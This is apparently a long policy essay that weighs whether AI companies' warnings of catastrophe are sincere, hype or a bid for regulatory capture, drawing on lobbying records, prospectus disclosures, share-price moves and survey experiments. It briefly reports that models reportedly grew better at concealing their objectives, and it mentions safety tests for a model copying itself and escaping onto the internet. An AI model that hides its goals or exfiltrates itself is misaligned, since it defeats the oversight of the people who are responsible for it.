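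Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, argues in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that governments should depart from existing computer regulation only where AI creates "marginal risk," a new class of risk that existing policy cannot handle. The early internet created one by enabling worms, programs that spread from computer to computer. He argues that AI has done nothing comparable. Many people called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet far more powerful models had been in use for years with little effect on security. Others predicted that deepfakes would distort the 2024 presidential election, but he had not seen one meaningful example.

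Casado's examples are a good reason to distrust confident predictions of harm from a particular model, but they are much weaker evidence about models that did not yet exist when he wrote. His standard is also so demanding that the rise in AI-assisted hacking that British authorities reported in 2026 might not meet it, because the attacks were not new in kind. A government facing many more attacks may reasonably want to act anyway. And if a disaster is irreversible, proof that satisfies Casado may arrive too late. Laws that require companies to test their models and publish the results would help supply the evidence he wants, but would also impose some of the compliance costs that libertarians object to.

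### Testing the mapping

Yandle's model explains how a restrictive law can gain enough support to pass, but it does not show that the believers are wrong. Sulfur pollution was harmful even though the scrubber rule enriched eastern coal producers, and Andreessen himself says that Bootleggers can exploit Baptists "even when the Baptists are right." When the believers are right, the sensible response is often to rewrite the rule so that it addresses the harm without protecting anyone from competition.

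The word "bootlegger" is also a poor fit for AI companies. Real bootleggers ignored the liquor laws, so Sunday closing did not reduce their sales. An AI company would have to obey the licensing law it asked for. In that respect it is more like Weyerhaeuser, which faced restrictions on its own land but smaller ones than other landowners did. Whether the company benefited would depend on the law's terms. A law that exempted models already on the market would resemble the easier standards for old power plants. A cap on how capable any model may become would restrict the leading company first, so the bootlegger theory does not easily explain why that company would support one, unless it expected the cap to fail or to be easy to evade.

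Government power over AI can also hurt an incumbent. The Economic Security Project recounts that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily shut down its two most capable models, three days after their launch. PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* reported that such restrictions led some customers to reconsider relying on a single company's model. On the other hand, Techdirt notes complaints that the government's new voluntary testing program favors larger companies because its criteria are secret. Both episodes show that officials have their own aims, so a company that invites regulation cannot be sure of getting the kind it wants.

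Stigler's theory is another reason to doubt that the Bootleggers must win. He expected industries to struggle to win a rule when the people it would hurt were organized and rich enough to fight it. For example, states with more livestock per rural resident took longer to license veterinarians, whose customers were farmers who shared an interest in cheap treatment. Strict AI licensing would hurt investors and technology companies that are far better organized than those farmers, and one such investor, Andreessen Horowitz, has helped pay for election campaigns against AI regulation.

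Andreessen has financial interests of his own. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in start-ups that would bear the costs of regulation, and when he wrote his essay he sat on the board of Meta, which was giving away the weights of its models. According to Disconnect, a newsletter critical of the technology industry, the firm was also one of the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency. But Techdirt lists it among the investors in OpenAI, which might profit from the cartel he describes. His investments, like Altman's, are a reason to check his claims, but they don't show whether licensing would protect incumbents.

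People who oppose regulation can form the same kind of coalition. Susan Dudley, who worked on regulation in several administrations, applies Yandle's theory to deregulation in *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) and finds the pattern universal, although which moral arguments win depends on who is in power. In AI, the believers include programmers who think anyone should be free to publish code and people who fear that China will overtake the United States. The profiteers are companies and investors who would save the cost of complying. Andreessen himself makes the moral case, calling the development of AI a "moral obligation" and restrictions on open-source AI an attack on free speech. He may well believe this, but he also says that bootleggers need sincere believers.

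### The same suspicion, opposite remedies

The two critiques sometimes sound alike. Andreessen uses a toaster, and Seymour a thermostat, to make much the same point, that software does not want anything. Both camps suspect company leaders of exaggerating what their machines can do, and fear that a few companies will end up controlling AI with the government's help.

Libertarian and progressive critics disagree about what to do. Andreessen's essay ends by proposing that large AI companies build "as fast and aggressively as they can" without government protection from competitors (reproduced in buchman.co.il's *Why AI will save the world*). Many progressives think this would give the companies the power they are accused of seeking. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024) proposes that the government build its own AI capacity and regulate private AI companies much like public utilities. CSET,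 a research center at Georgetown University, warns that doing nothing may also entrench large incumbents, because they already control much of what a new AI company needs. If so, blocking a licensing law would not be enough to keep the market open.

Libertarians can reply that the progressives are Baptists too. Andreessen lists ethicists as paid alarmists alongside people who study extinction, and treats fears about jobs and inequality as part of the same panic. R Street likewise thinks that fear of unemployment gives companies a chance to shape legislation. A law against discrimination by hiring software can require audits and lawyers, just as a law against dangerous models can. By Stigler's reasoning, the industry would also try to capture the agency that enforces the discrimination law.

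Progressives answer that companies can also gain when governments decide not to write rules, which is a charge of capture without licensing. 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen manifesto says AI regulation is a form of murder* criticizes a later Andreessen essay, arguing that leaving decisions about technology to markets favors venture capitalists. Glickman and Kak, of Stony Brook University and the AI Now Institute, argue that talk of an arms race with China makes any restraint on corporate power look unpatriotic. They add that promoting national monopolies does not necessarily make a country more competitive.

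The two camps are closest to agreement on the courts. Gebru wants judges to hold AI companies liable under existing laws. In 1999 Yandle preferred the common law, in which judges decide disputes case by case, to detailed federal rules on pollution. He argued that judges had shut polluters down, and that their decisions were too unpredictable for a national industry to build a cartel around.

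## The reply: the warnings are sincere and costly to the companies

Most of these critics assume that warning of extinction benefits an AI company. Scott Alexander denies this in an essay published on 15 October 2026, when commentators were describing the companies' appeals for a slowdown as a conspiracy to raise their share prices. He writes that many debates about AI are hard to resolve but this one isn't, and he calls every version of the story "clearly false."

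Two of his arguments are about whether the warnings are sincere. He says that outside experts are as worried as company staff, and that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. His third argument, that the plot would be dumb, is about whether the warnings benefit the companies, so it would weaken the accusation the most if it is right.

### What a company risks

Warning of catastrophe can hurt a company if a government believes the warning and acts on it. The export controls of June 2026 kept Anthropic's two best models offline for 18 days, according to the Economic Security Project. The Commerce Department lifted the controls after the company agreed to work with officials on safety protocols and to report malicious activity it detected. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reserved the right to reimpose them. A hostile op-ed in the Washington Examiner, *How Anthropic’s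 ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America*, blames the company's own rhetoric for inviting government control, yet also accuses it of a "regulatory capture scheme," even though the controls restricted Anthropic itself. But the warnings may not have been the main cause, because Washington was already in a dispute with the company. In February the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because it would not drop limits on military use of its models.

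Warnings also help plaintiffs. A negligence case depends partly on whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm, and a chief executive who has predicted a catastrophe in print can hardly call it unforeseeable. Cigarette companies, which also had reason to fear lawsuits, publicly denied that smoking was harmful.

The effect on customers is harder to judge. A warning that AI could kill everyone might lead a buyer to trust it with invoices, as the hype claim implies, but a bank's risk officer might conclude that it should not have access to the bank's accounts.

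Employees may take the warnings more seriously than would be useful for marketing. Coxon left Anthropic over them. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic think their strongest internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones. Politicians are also tiring of the subject. In October, Curi (2026) summed up *Washington's message to AI execs* as "please shut up" and called the current AI leaders a "monumental political liability."

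A company could get most of the gains critics describe, such as investment, recruits and influence over the rules, in ways that hurt it less than warning of catastrophe. To look powerful, it can publish test results or a mathematical proof without saying that AI could kill people.

In 2017, Page Hedley, a lawyer whom Amodei had hired to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics, outlined a coalition of AI laboratories that might avert a "catastrophic" arms race. Hedley told *The New Yorker*, in a passage Alexander quotes, that Greg Brockman didn't understand how this would help OpenAI beat its competitors and kept asking how to raise more money. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that Brockman was looking for a commercial advantage and didn't see one in the safety plan.

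None of this rules out a plot, since executives often misjudge their interests and could have planned warnings that hurt their own companies. The warnings could also help one company even if they hurt the industry. If demand for AI survives the alarm, a company that calls the technology dangerous and itself careful might lose a little business along with everyone else but win more from its rivals.

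### Why aircraft makers keep quiet

If frightening people sold products, other industries would probably do it too. No aircraft maker advertises that its next plane may crash, and Kayser-Bril noted that the nuclear industry did not advertise its dangers either. American drug commercials list side effects, but only because the law requires it.

These industries did not need to frighten the public to win favorable rules, either. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), an opinion column in The Alpena News, points out that the Civil Aeronautics Board never approved a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline) in 40 years. The existing carriers had this protection while they assured passengers that flying was safe. Their history suggests that a company can win protection from competitors without warning the public that its product might kill people.

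The comparison with planes is limited because the dangerous ability in AI is often also the useful one, whereas a plane's tendency to crash is no sign that it flies well. On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. According to VandeHei and Allen, the attack would take an impractical amount of computing power, but it worried cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group. The disclosure was a warning that also advertised the models very well. Arms manufacturers, whose products are also useful because they are dangerous, boast of destructive power because their customers expect it to harm other people.

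AI companies also warn mostly about systems they have not yet released, so a customer can fear a future model and still renew a subscription to the current one.

Other technology companies are a closer comparison, and for years most of their leaders played the danger down. When an interviewer asked Mark Zuckerberg in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical." Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea "overhyped" in 2018. Jensen Huang profits from almost any enthusiasm for AI, because his company, Nvidia, makes most of the chips that train large AI models, yet in 2023 he compared the technology to a microwave oven. Zuckerberg evidently expected warnings about AI to harm his interests. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he invited Elon Musk to a meeting in 2014 to get him to tone down his warnings, because he did not want lawmakers to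 think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

Altman also warned less as OpenAI grew. Six months after he signed the extinction statement, he told an interviewer he did not think "we're all going to go extinct." In a September 2024 essay on the future of AI, the only drawback he specified was disruption to the labor market. If warnings sell AI, a company with more to sell should have warned more. A critic can answer that Altman used fear of AI to attract money when OpenAI was small and stopped once regulation came closer. That is possible, but he returned to the warnings in 2026, so the critic needs a further motive, most obviously the company's planned share sale.

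### Companies that ask for limits

In September 2026 the four biggest AI laboratories went beyond warnings and backed a slowdown, accepting that it might reduce their growth, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

The requests of 30 November were more detailed. As VandeHei and Allen describe them, Amodei's proposals include making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Altman and Brockman want laboratories to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold of intelligence. They warned that people might be unable to control even a "perfectly aligned" AI, one whose goals match its makers', if it were far beyond human understanding. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said that week that there was "no path forward without regulation."

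VandeHei and Allen are inclined to believe the companies because such requests are so unusual. But Stigler's truckers and oil refiners show that businesses often welcome limits on their competitors, so a company's request for regulation is weak evidence of sincerity. It matters more whether the company asks for limits on itself or only on its competitors. Truckers wanted fewer new trucking companies, but they did not ask Washington to stop them from buying faster trucks.

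A mandatory wait before using its best model would shrink the leading company's lead. But if the wait applied to every company, it could also save them money, because none would have to spend as much to keep up with the others. This is the cartel that Sacks suspects. A critic could accept that the companies want to slow down and still say that they want it partly for the money.

### When a warning is cheap

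The costs described so far arise only if somebody acts on the warnings. If nobody does, an executive can look responsible at little cost to the company, and the argument that the plot would be dumb is much weaker. A Jacobin caption in September read, "It hasn't hurt business." The companies might have grown even faster without the warnings, but any damage was bearable.

Executives have some reason to expect governments to delay. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described political inaction in Washington three days after Amodei's September appeal, and no law followed that autumn. Executives who expect delay can ask for strict rules without much fear of getting them.

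The rules may also be mild. In 2023 Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute pointed to a "very, very delicate phrasing" in OpenAI's calls for regulation, which covered only AGI or models above some threshold. West thought technology companies knew regulation was coming and supported modest rules to prevent bolder ones.

OpenAI's more recent proposals are open to a similar objection. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a 2026 framework from the company and found that it specified preemption, meaning federal law that overrides state law, far more fully than the methods for measuring danger, the thresholds or the institutions that would assess models. Most of what the system needs does not exist yet, and OpenAI left policymakers to create much of it. If Congress enacted only the fully specified parts, it would override state rules and put little in their place.

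Oil companies have shown that sincere promises can be abandoned. The New Republic recounts that before the 2021 United Nations climate talks in Glasgow, a few European producers published fairly plausible plans to cut back oil and gas. They seem to have feared that governments would soon force them to, and some of the alternatives suited their business. Governments never did, and the companies dropped most of the plans, though they need not have been lying in 2021. Even the greener ones kept lobbying throughout against laws they disliked. The magazine considers the AI companies' proposals different. One difference is that the oil producers were mostly describing what they would do themselves, whereas Amodei now wants a law, which his company could not abandon on its own.

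The companies' own behavior is therefore better evidence than their appeals. On 18 September, Legum (2026) called Amodei's remedies "relatively toothless" in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was reining in its models. This was fair at the time. By the end of November, Amodei had written that the company had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training its next model by six weeks. Six weeks is a real but small sacrifice in a close race, and Anthropic itself chose the length of the delay.

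The rejoinder shows that warnings don't always harm the companies that make them. It is less convincing as evidence of a plan, because an executive who relies on governments to do nothing is taking a considerable risk. The 18 days that Anthropic's models spent offline show what happens when governments do act. The rejoinder is more convincing as a description of people who mean what they say and have not yet suffered much for saying it.

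### Honest people, wrong authors

Sincere fear does not necessarily make a company more trustworthy. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, responds to a later Alexander essay about whether worried employees should quit and go public. Buterin says Alexander wants to leave room for another plan, in which the "good" companies build very powerful AI as fast as they can, then use their lead to make it safe before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin thinks this is much the same as openly trying to dominate the technology. Someone who believes that AI could end the world and that he is one of the good guys has a strong reason to gather power, even if he is sincere.

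Several critics therefore accept that the warnings are sincere but object to the companies' role in writing the rules. In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, Stoller (2026) considers the risk that the people building AI will decide how they are governed more immediate than the risk of extinction. Noah, in *The New Republic*, also wants rules that the companies did not design.

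Dave Karpf makes the most detailed case, in Tech Policy Press. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and he trusts Amodei's sincerity more than Altman's or Musk's. But he objects that good intentions bend under commercial pressure in predictable ways. His suspicion that Amodei favors measures Anthropic already takes is reasonable for testing and auditing. It applies less easily to Amodei's call for coordination with China, which seems unlikely to give Anthropic an advantage over OpenAI.

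Karpf's best example is the proposal to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access like an employee's. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them, under threat of heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned what Anthropic's engineers earn, the money would come from people with a stake in the company, and if they earned a fifth as much, they would soon apply for jobs at Anthropic. He expects something like the relationship between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

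Amodei had already answered the general suspicion in an August argument reported by *Fortune*. He said that the effect of regulation depends on its content, and that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" (Fortune (2026)). His November plan also partly answers Karpf's objection, because it would legally require outside evaluation, but it is less clear that it solves the problem of pay. Congress could borrow more from banking than Amodei did. The federal agency that supervises national banks employs its own examiners and pays them from mandatory fees on the banks. An AI agency could do the same, although it would still have to keep its best examiners from leaving for companies such as Anthropic.

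## Whether talk of catastrophe raises investment or crowds out present harms

Whatever the speakers believe, the hype claim and the distraction claim both depend on how investors, the public and legislators respond.

### What companies tell investors

People who make the hype claim often conflate the warning that AI may kill everyone with the promise that AGI is near and could do much of the work employers now pay people to do. Investors have an obvious reason to fund software that could do that work. The warning helps a company raise money only if it makes the promise more believable. Mark Zuckerberg made the promise without the warning in a 2025 essay about "personal superintelligence."

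Two pitches that became public rely on the promise of AI. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that the money would help it build AGI and spread the economic benefits widely. In an investor document that TechCrunch obtained in 2023, Anthropic predicted that AI models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Neither pitch depends on investors believing that AI might kill them. But two documents are a small sample, and executives may say other things in meetings.

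Anthropic published a prospectus for its planned share sale on 26 October 2026. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of its 335 pages cover risks to the investment, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts that section at 69,800 words, against 15,600 for Meta. A long risk section need not warn of catastrophe, though. The second longest in the same comparison, at 50,400 words, was from the quantum computing company Quantinuum.

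Among the risk factors in its S-1, Anthropic tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that people inside the company share this concern, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The company also discloses that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

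These passages are poor evidence that Anthropic uses fear to sell shares, because they were largely required by law. American companies that sell shares to the public must disclose important risks, and shareholders who lose money can sue over one that was left out. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. Omitting that risk from the prospectus would have been reckless, even if including it scared buyers away.

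The filing does make the warnings riskier to give. In September The State of AI, an online publication, argued that Anthropic had for years been able to talk about existential risk with unusually few drawbacks, and that doing so had set it apart from its competitors. Now the company's officers and directors would have to sign a description of the danger.

The danger also appears in the part of the prospectus meant to attract buyers. In a letter to prospective shareholders, Anthropic's founders write that they started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. Ortutay notes that Anthropic presents the share sale as a step toward reducing the risks. This marketing is narrower than the hype claim describes, because it uses danger to promote one company as careful rather than to promote AI in general.

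In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who takes the risk of extinction very seriously, complains that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly, plays down the danger and tries to make Anthropic sound like a normal business. On his reading, the core of the business plan is to have AI improve AI, and Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve this. Nolan, by contrast, calls the risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. Both can be right, since disclosures that shock Wall Street may seem mild to Anthropic's own staff. But if talk of extinction helped sell shares, Anthropic had little reason to play down the danger in a document written for that purpose.

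### The rise in funding

Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total fundraising at $141 billion, so years of warnings have not frightened investors away. But *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence that the warnings attracted them.

The seven authors, most of them philosophers, turn the distraction claim into a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

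- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation.
- AI companies get to frame public discussion around future risks.
- Politicians concentrate their bills on future systems.

The second premise is that talk with these effects distracts from the harm AI does today. The conclusion follows from the premises, so the paper examines whether the premises are true.

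They accept that investment rose sharply, with funding for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) growing almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion in 2023. But they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than warnings of catastrophe. In their view, it made investors want to fund AI, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction. Investment and worry would then have risen together even if neither caused the other. The timing gives this some support, because Microsoft announced a further multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, two months before the pause letter and four before the extinction statement.

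Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. That is a reason to check the paper's reasoning carefully. On investment, Swoboda and colleagues report only an absence of evidence. They did not run a test that could have detected an effect, even one as large as a billion dollars.

Their reconstruction also weakens the critics' position unnecessarily by combining the four effects into a single premise, so that refuting one effect defeats the whole argument. A critic could drop the claim about investment and still hold that executives dominate the debate.

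Studies of the press don't fill the gap in the evidence. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (Pedersen, 2024) examined 55 articles touching on education from *The Globe and Mail* and *The Economist*, published up to May 2023. Fear, vulnerability or existential risk appeared in 19 of them, and the overwhelming abilities of AI in 27. Pedersen treats both themes as part of the same hype, which she says got people to adopt the technology. But her study counts articles and does not measure adoption, and ChatGPT had gained a million users within days of its launch, before most of the alarming coverage.

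### How share prices reacted

No event study appears to have isolated the effect of warnings about AI catastrophe on companies' value. Economists often use event studies to measure how a piece of news affected a company's value. They estimate how the shares would have moved that day, given the movement of the whole market, and attribute any difference from the actual movement to the news. This works only if no other important news arrived at the same time.

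A cruder method could mislead. Nvidia's shares began soaring in late May 2023, when the company forecast far higher revenue than investors expected. The following week, on 30 May, its market value passed $1 trillion for the first time. The Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement the same day, so a believer in the hype claim could treat the timing as proof.

Amodei's call for a slowdown appeared on a Saturday in September 2026. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that a widely used index of semiconductor shares fell almost 6 percent on Monday morning, while Alphabet (Google's parent company) rose almost 2 percent, Microsoft 1.6 percent and Meta about 1.4 percent. *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (The News International, 2026) reports that Nvidia closed down 3.3 percent and its competitor AMD 4 percent.

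If the warnings had worked as advertising for AI, chipmakers should have gained, because more powerful AI generally needs more chips. The financial analyst Gil Luria gave Roytburg an explanation for the split. Chipmakers depend on other companies building data centers. Google and Microsoft pay for those data centers, so if progress slowed, they could stop building and collect the profits from what they already have. On this account, investors were pricing in a cut in spending and responding little to how impressive AI seemed. This explanation counts against the hype claim, but it gives some support to the suspicion that a joint slowdown would save the biggest companies money.

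Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares that day, so the closest measure of how investors reacted was the share price of SoftBank, one of OpenAI's biggest investors. It fell 10 percent in Japan (Sunil, 2026, *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown*). But Altman had also confirmed that OpenAI was postponing its share sale until 2027, which alone could have disappointed SoftBank's shareholders.

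Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) lists other events that could have moved stocks, including the closure of a Saudi oil pipeline, a 30-year Treasury yield of 5.38 percent and market prices that implied an 88 percent chance of higher interest rates that week. Even so, the S&P 500 lost less than half a percent. Amodei had also proposed that the industry slow down, which would hurt chipmakers' sales whether or not anyone believed his warning of danger. Luria doubted that the proposal would reduce sales, since no laboratory had announced that it would stop training models. A better test would need a prominent warning that came without any proposal to build less, on a day with little other market news.

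### Two models too dangerous to release

OpenAI and Anthropic have each drawn attention to a model by holding it back. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could continue a passage of text more fluently than earlier systems. The company at first published only a small version, saying that people might use the full model to produce fake news, spam or impersonations. It later released larger versions in stages. Many newspapers reported that OpenAI had built an AI too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity.

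The accusation is plausible as far as attention goes, since a text generator that few people outside the field would otherwise have noticed became international news. The timing also looks convenient. OpenAI set up a company that could take outside investment in March, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. But OpenAI had no product for the public to buy until the following year, and a company like Microsoft could have its own engineers examine the technology instead of relying on headlines.

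The warning turned out to be a poor forecast. In August 2019 two recent Brown University graduates published a model the same size as the full GPT-2, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its caution was probably unnecessary in hindsight, but may still have been sincere in February, when nobody had studied how people would use such a model.

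The case of Claude Mythos Preview is harder for critics. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the model only to selected organizations, so that they could secure their software, because of what it described as a leap in hacking ability. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to turn software flaws into working attacks, which put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend, but found the practical gain in discovering flaws unclear.

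Anthropic's claim was therefore partly accurate advertising. The uncertain part matters because an organization must find the flaws in its software before it can repair them. But Mythos could do something dangerous that earlier models did less well, so critics cannot dismiss the warning as an invention, as the idea of criti-hype implies they can.

The restriction may still have helped sales. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Two months of news about a restricted model is good publicity for a similar one that people can buy. The delay also gave defenders a head start and Anthropic time to build the safeguards, and a company might want these benefits as well as the publicity.

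Both companies held their models back because of the risk of misuse by ordinary criminals and propagandists, not the risk of human extinction. Outsiders could test the relevant abilities once they had access. The two cases support the idea that danger attracts attention, but they are weaker evidence about warnings of extinction, which mostly concern future systems that no customer can try.

### Whether frightening headlines distract the public

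Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction claim more directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one experiment.

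In the experiments, one group read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of *The New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

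If the distraction claim holds for individuals, people who read about extinction should rate present harms lower than the control group does. The table shows how much higher or lower they rated each item.

| What participants rated | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28 on a 5-point scale | +0.25 on a 5-point scale |
| AI's capability to cause present harm | +0.18 on a 5-point scale | +0.12 on a 5-point scale (not significant) |
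| Likelihood of present harm | +0.36 on a 10-point scale (not significant) | +0.07 on a 10-point scale (not significant) |
| Impact of present harm | −0.42 on a 10-point scale (borderline) | +0.11 on a 10-point scale (not significant) |

"Not significant" here means that chance could easily explain the result after a correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many will produce a few apparent effects by luck.

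The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe but did not generally make present harms seem less serious. In the first experiment, they also made AI seem more capable of causing present harm. In the third, participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

The exception is the drop of 0.42 in the perceived impact of present harms, which is in the direction critics predict and narrowly missed the usual standard of significance after the correction. The larger third experiment did not reproduce the drop, so it may have been a fluke. But that experiment was not an exact repeat, because participants rated every statement in each category rather than one. Hoes and Gilardi conclude in the text that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction, which describes the results better than their title does.

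Rating scales also don't make participants choose between risks. A participant can rate extinction and deepfakes at 9 out of 10 each, but an editor who puts one on the front page has to move the other elsewhere. In the first two experiments, Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to rank outcomes, which comes closer to forcing a choice, but they based their test of distraction on the ratings. And participants answered after reading a handful of headlines once, whereas critics worry about years of coverage.

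### What legislators attend to

Legislators face stricter limits on their attention than survey participants do. Time a committee spends on extinction is time it can't spend on wage theft, and the people who testify help shape what the committee thinks AI is. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes individuals from institutions in this way. It takes Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence that warnings of catastrophe don't distract individuals from present harms, but leaves open whether they affect institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It also cites researchers who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

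Writing for AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril argues that official language changed after the warnings of 2023, and his European example, von der Leyen's speech that September, does show a change. But his claim that American government documents from 2016 never listed the collapse of society among AI's risks is too strong. The White House's main report on AI that year, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, described a scenario in which people lose control of super-intelligent machines and may even die out, though it concluded that such long-term concerns should have little effect on current policy. Officials already knew about the idea, but Kayser-Bril could still argue that they took it more seriously after 2023.

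Kayser-Bril also thinks Elon Musk had used the same trick before. In 2013 Musk promoted the hyperloop, a system of passenger capsules that existed only on paper, and Kayser-Bril says Musk's aim was to stop a planned high-speed railway in California. The comparison is loose, because fear of extinction doesn't give politicians a substitute for a law against discrimination, whereas the hyperloop was an attractive substitute for the railway.

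Swoboda and colleagues have the better evidence on changes in what officials do, which matter more than changes in what they say. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems in 2024 and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses as well as more distant dangers. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, kept strict requirements for AI used in hiring and credit decisions and added duties for makers of the most capable general models. In these cases, measures against catastrophe either accompanied measures against present harms or failed while those passed.

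Swoboda and colleagues also cite a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, who found that Google searches related to AI ethics had held steady or grown and that organizations working on it were still receiving money. These are coarse measures. If funding for AI ethics grew by a tenth while funding for research on extinction doubled, a critic could reasonably say that AI ethics had been crowded out, even though its funding had grown. The figures also don't show what would have happened without the warnings.

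The paper acknowledges that some trade-offs are real. Removing biased and toxic material from training data makes sense to someone worried about discrimination, but may seem useless to someone worried about a system that escapes control. A regulator with a fixed budget would have to choose how much to spend on such work.

Parts of the British state have disagreed about which AI risks to prioritize. In November 2023 the government hosted an international summit on AI safety that emphasized existential risk. About three months later, a House of Lords committee called the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer problems, a judgment discussed in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Those problems included cyberattacks, terrorist content and child sexual exploitation material. The committee thought a catastrophe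 less likely but did not rule it out.

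## What AI companies asked for in 2023 and lobbied for afterwards

The capture claim can be tested against the public record. If AI companies used warnings to win protection from competitors, the rules they proposed should have burdened small developers, and their lobbyists should have supported such rules once legislators considered them.

### Altman's licensing agency

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee alongside Gary Marcus and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer. Senator John Kennedy asked each of them for two or three specific reforms (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Altman wanted a new agency that could grant and revoke licenses for any project "above a certain scale of capabilities." He also wanted models to pass safety tests before release, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet. Outside experts would audit the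 results.

Senator Jon Ossoff then asked what such a law would cover. Altman answered that it should not hold back smaller companies, open-source models or researchers working on a small scale. He thought the easiest approach would be a compute threshold, with the rule applying only above a set amount of computation used in training. He would have preferred a threshold based on dangerous abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents.

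Later in the hearing he told Senator Peter Welch that "the regulatory pressure should be on us, it should be on Google." He said one danger of regulation was a burden that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't." He did not propose exempting small developers completely, because he thought a smaller model could still do great harm. Marcus agreed with all of this and also warned of regulatory capture, with rules so heavy that "only the big players" could follow them.

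Taken at face value, this is nearly the opposite of what the capture claim predicts. But critics can find support elsewhere in the testimony. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licenses for models approaching AGI, not for what models could do in 2023, so OpenAI could have gone on selling GPT-4 without one. When Senator Cory Booker asked about the concentration of the industry, Altman said that only a few companies would be able to build the most advanced models, which had dangers but also the benefit of leaving fewer companies to watch. That is true, but it also suits OpenAI, which is one of those companies.

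In the milder written version, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) suggested that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models "above a crucial threshold of capabilities." Registration might mean little more than telling an agency that a model exists.

The large companies had no common plan. IBM was a far older incumbent than OpenAI, but it asked for less regulation. Montgomery opposed a new agency and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. Senator Lindsey Graham, who wanted an agency that could put a company out of business, was plainly surprised.

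### Inspectors for superintelligence and licenses for data centers

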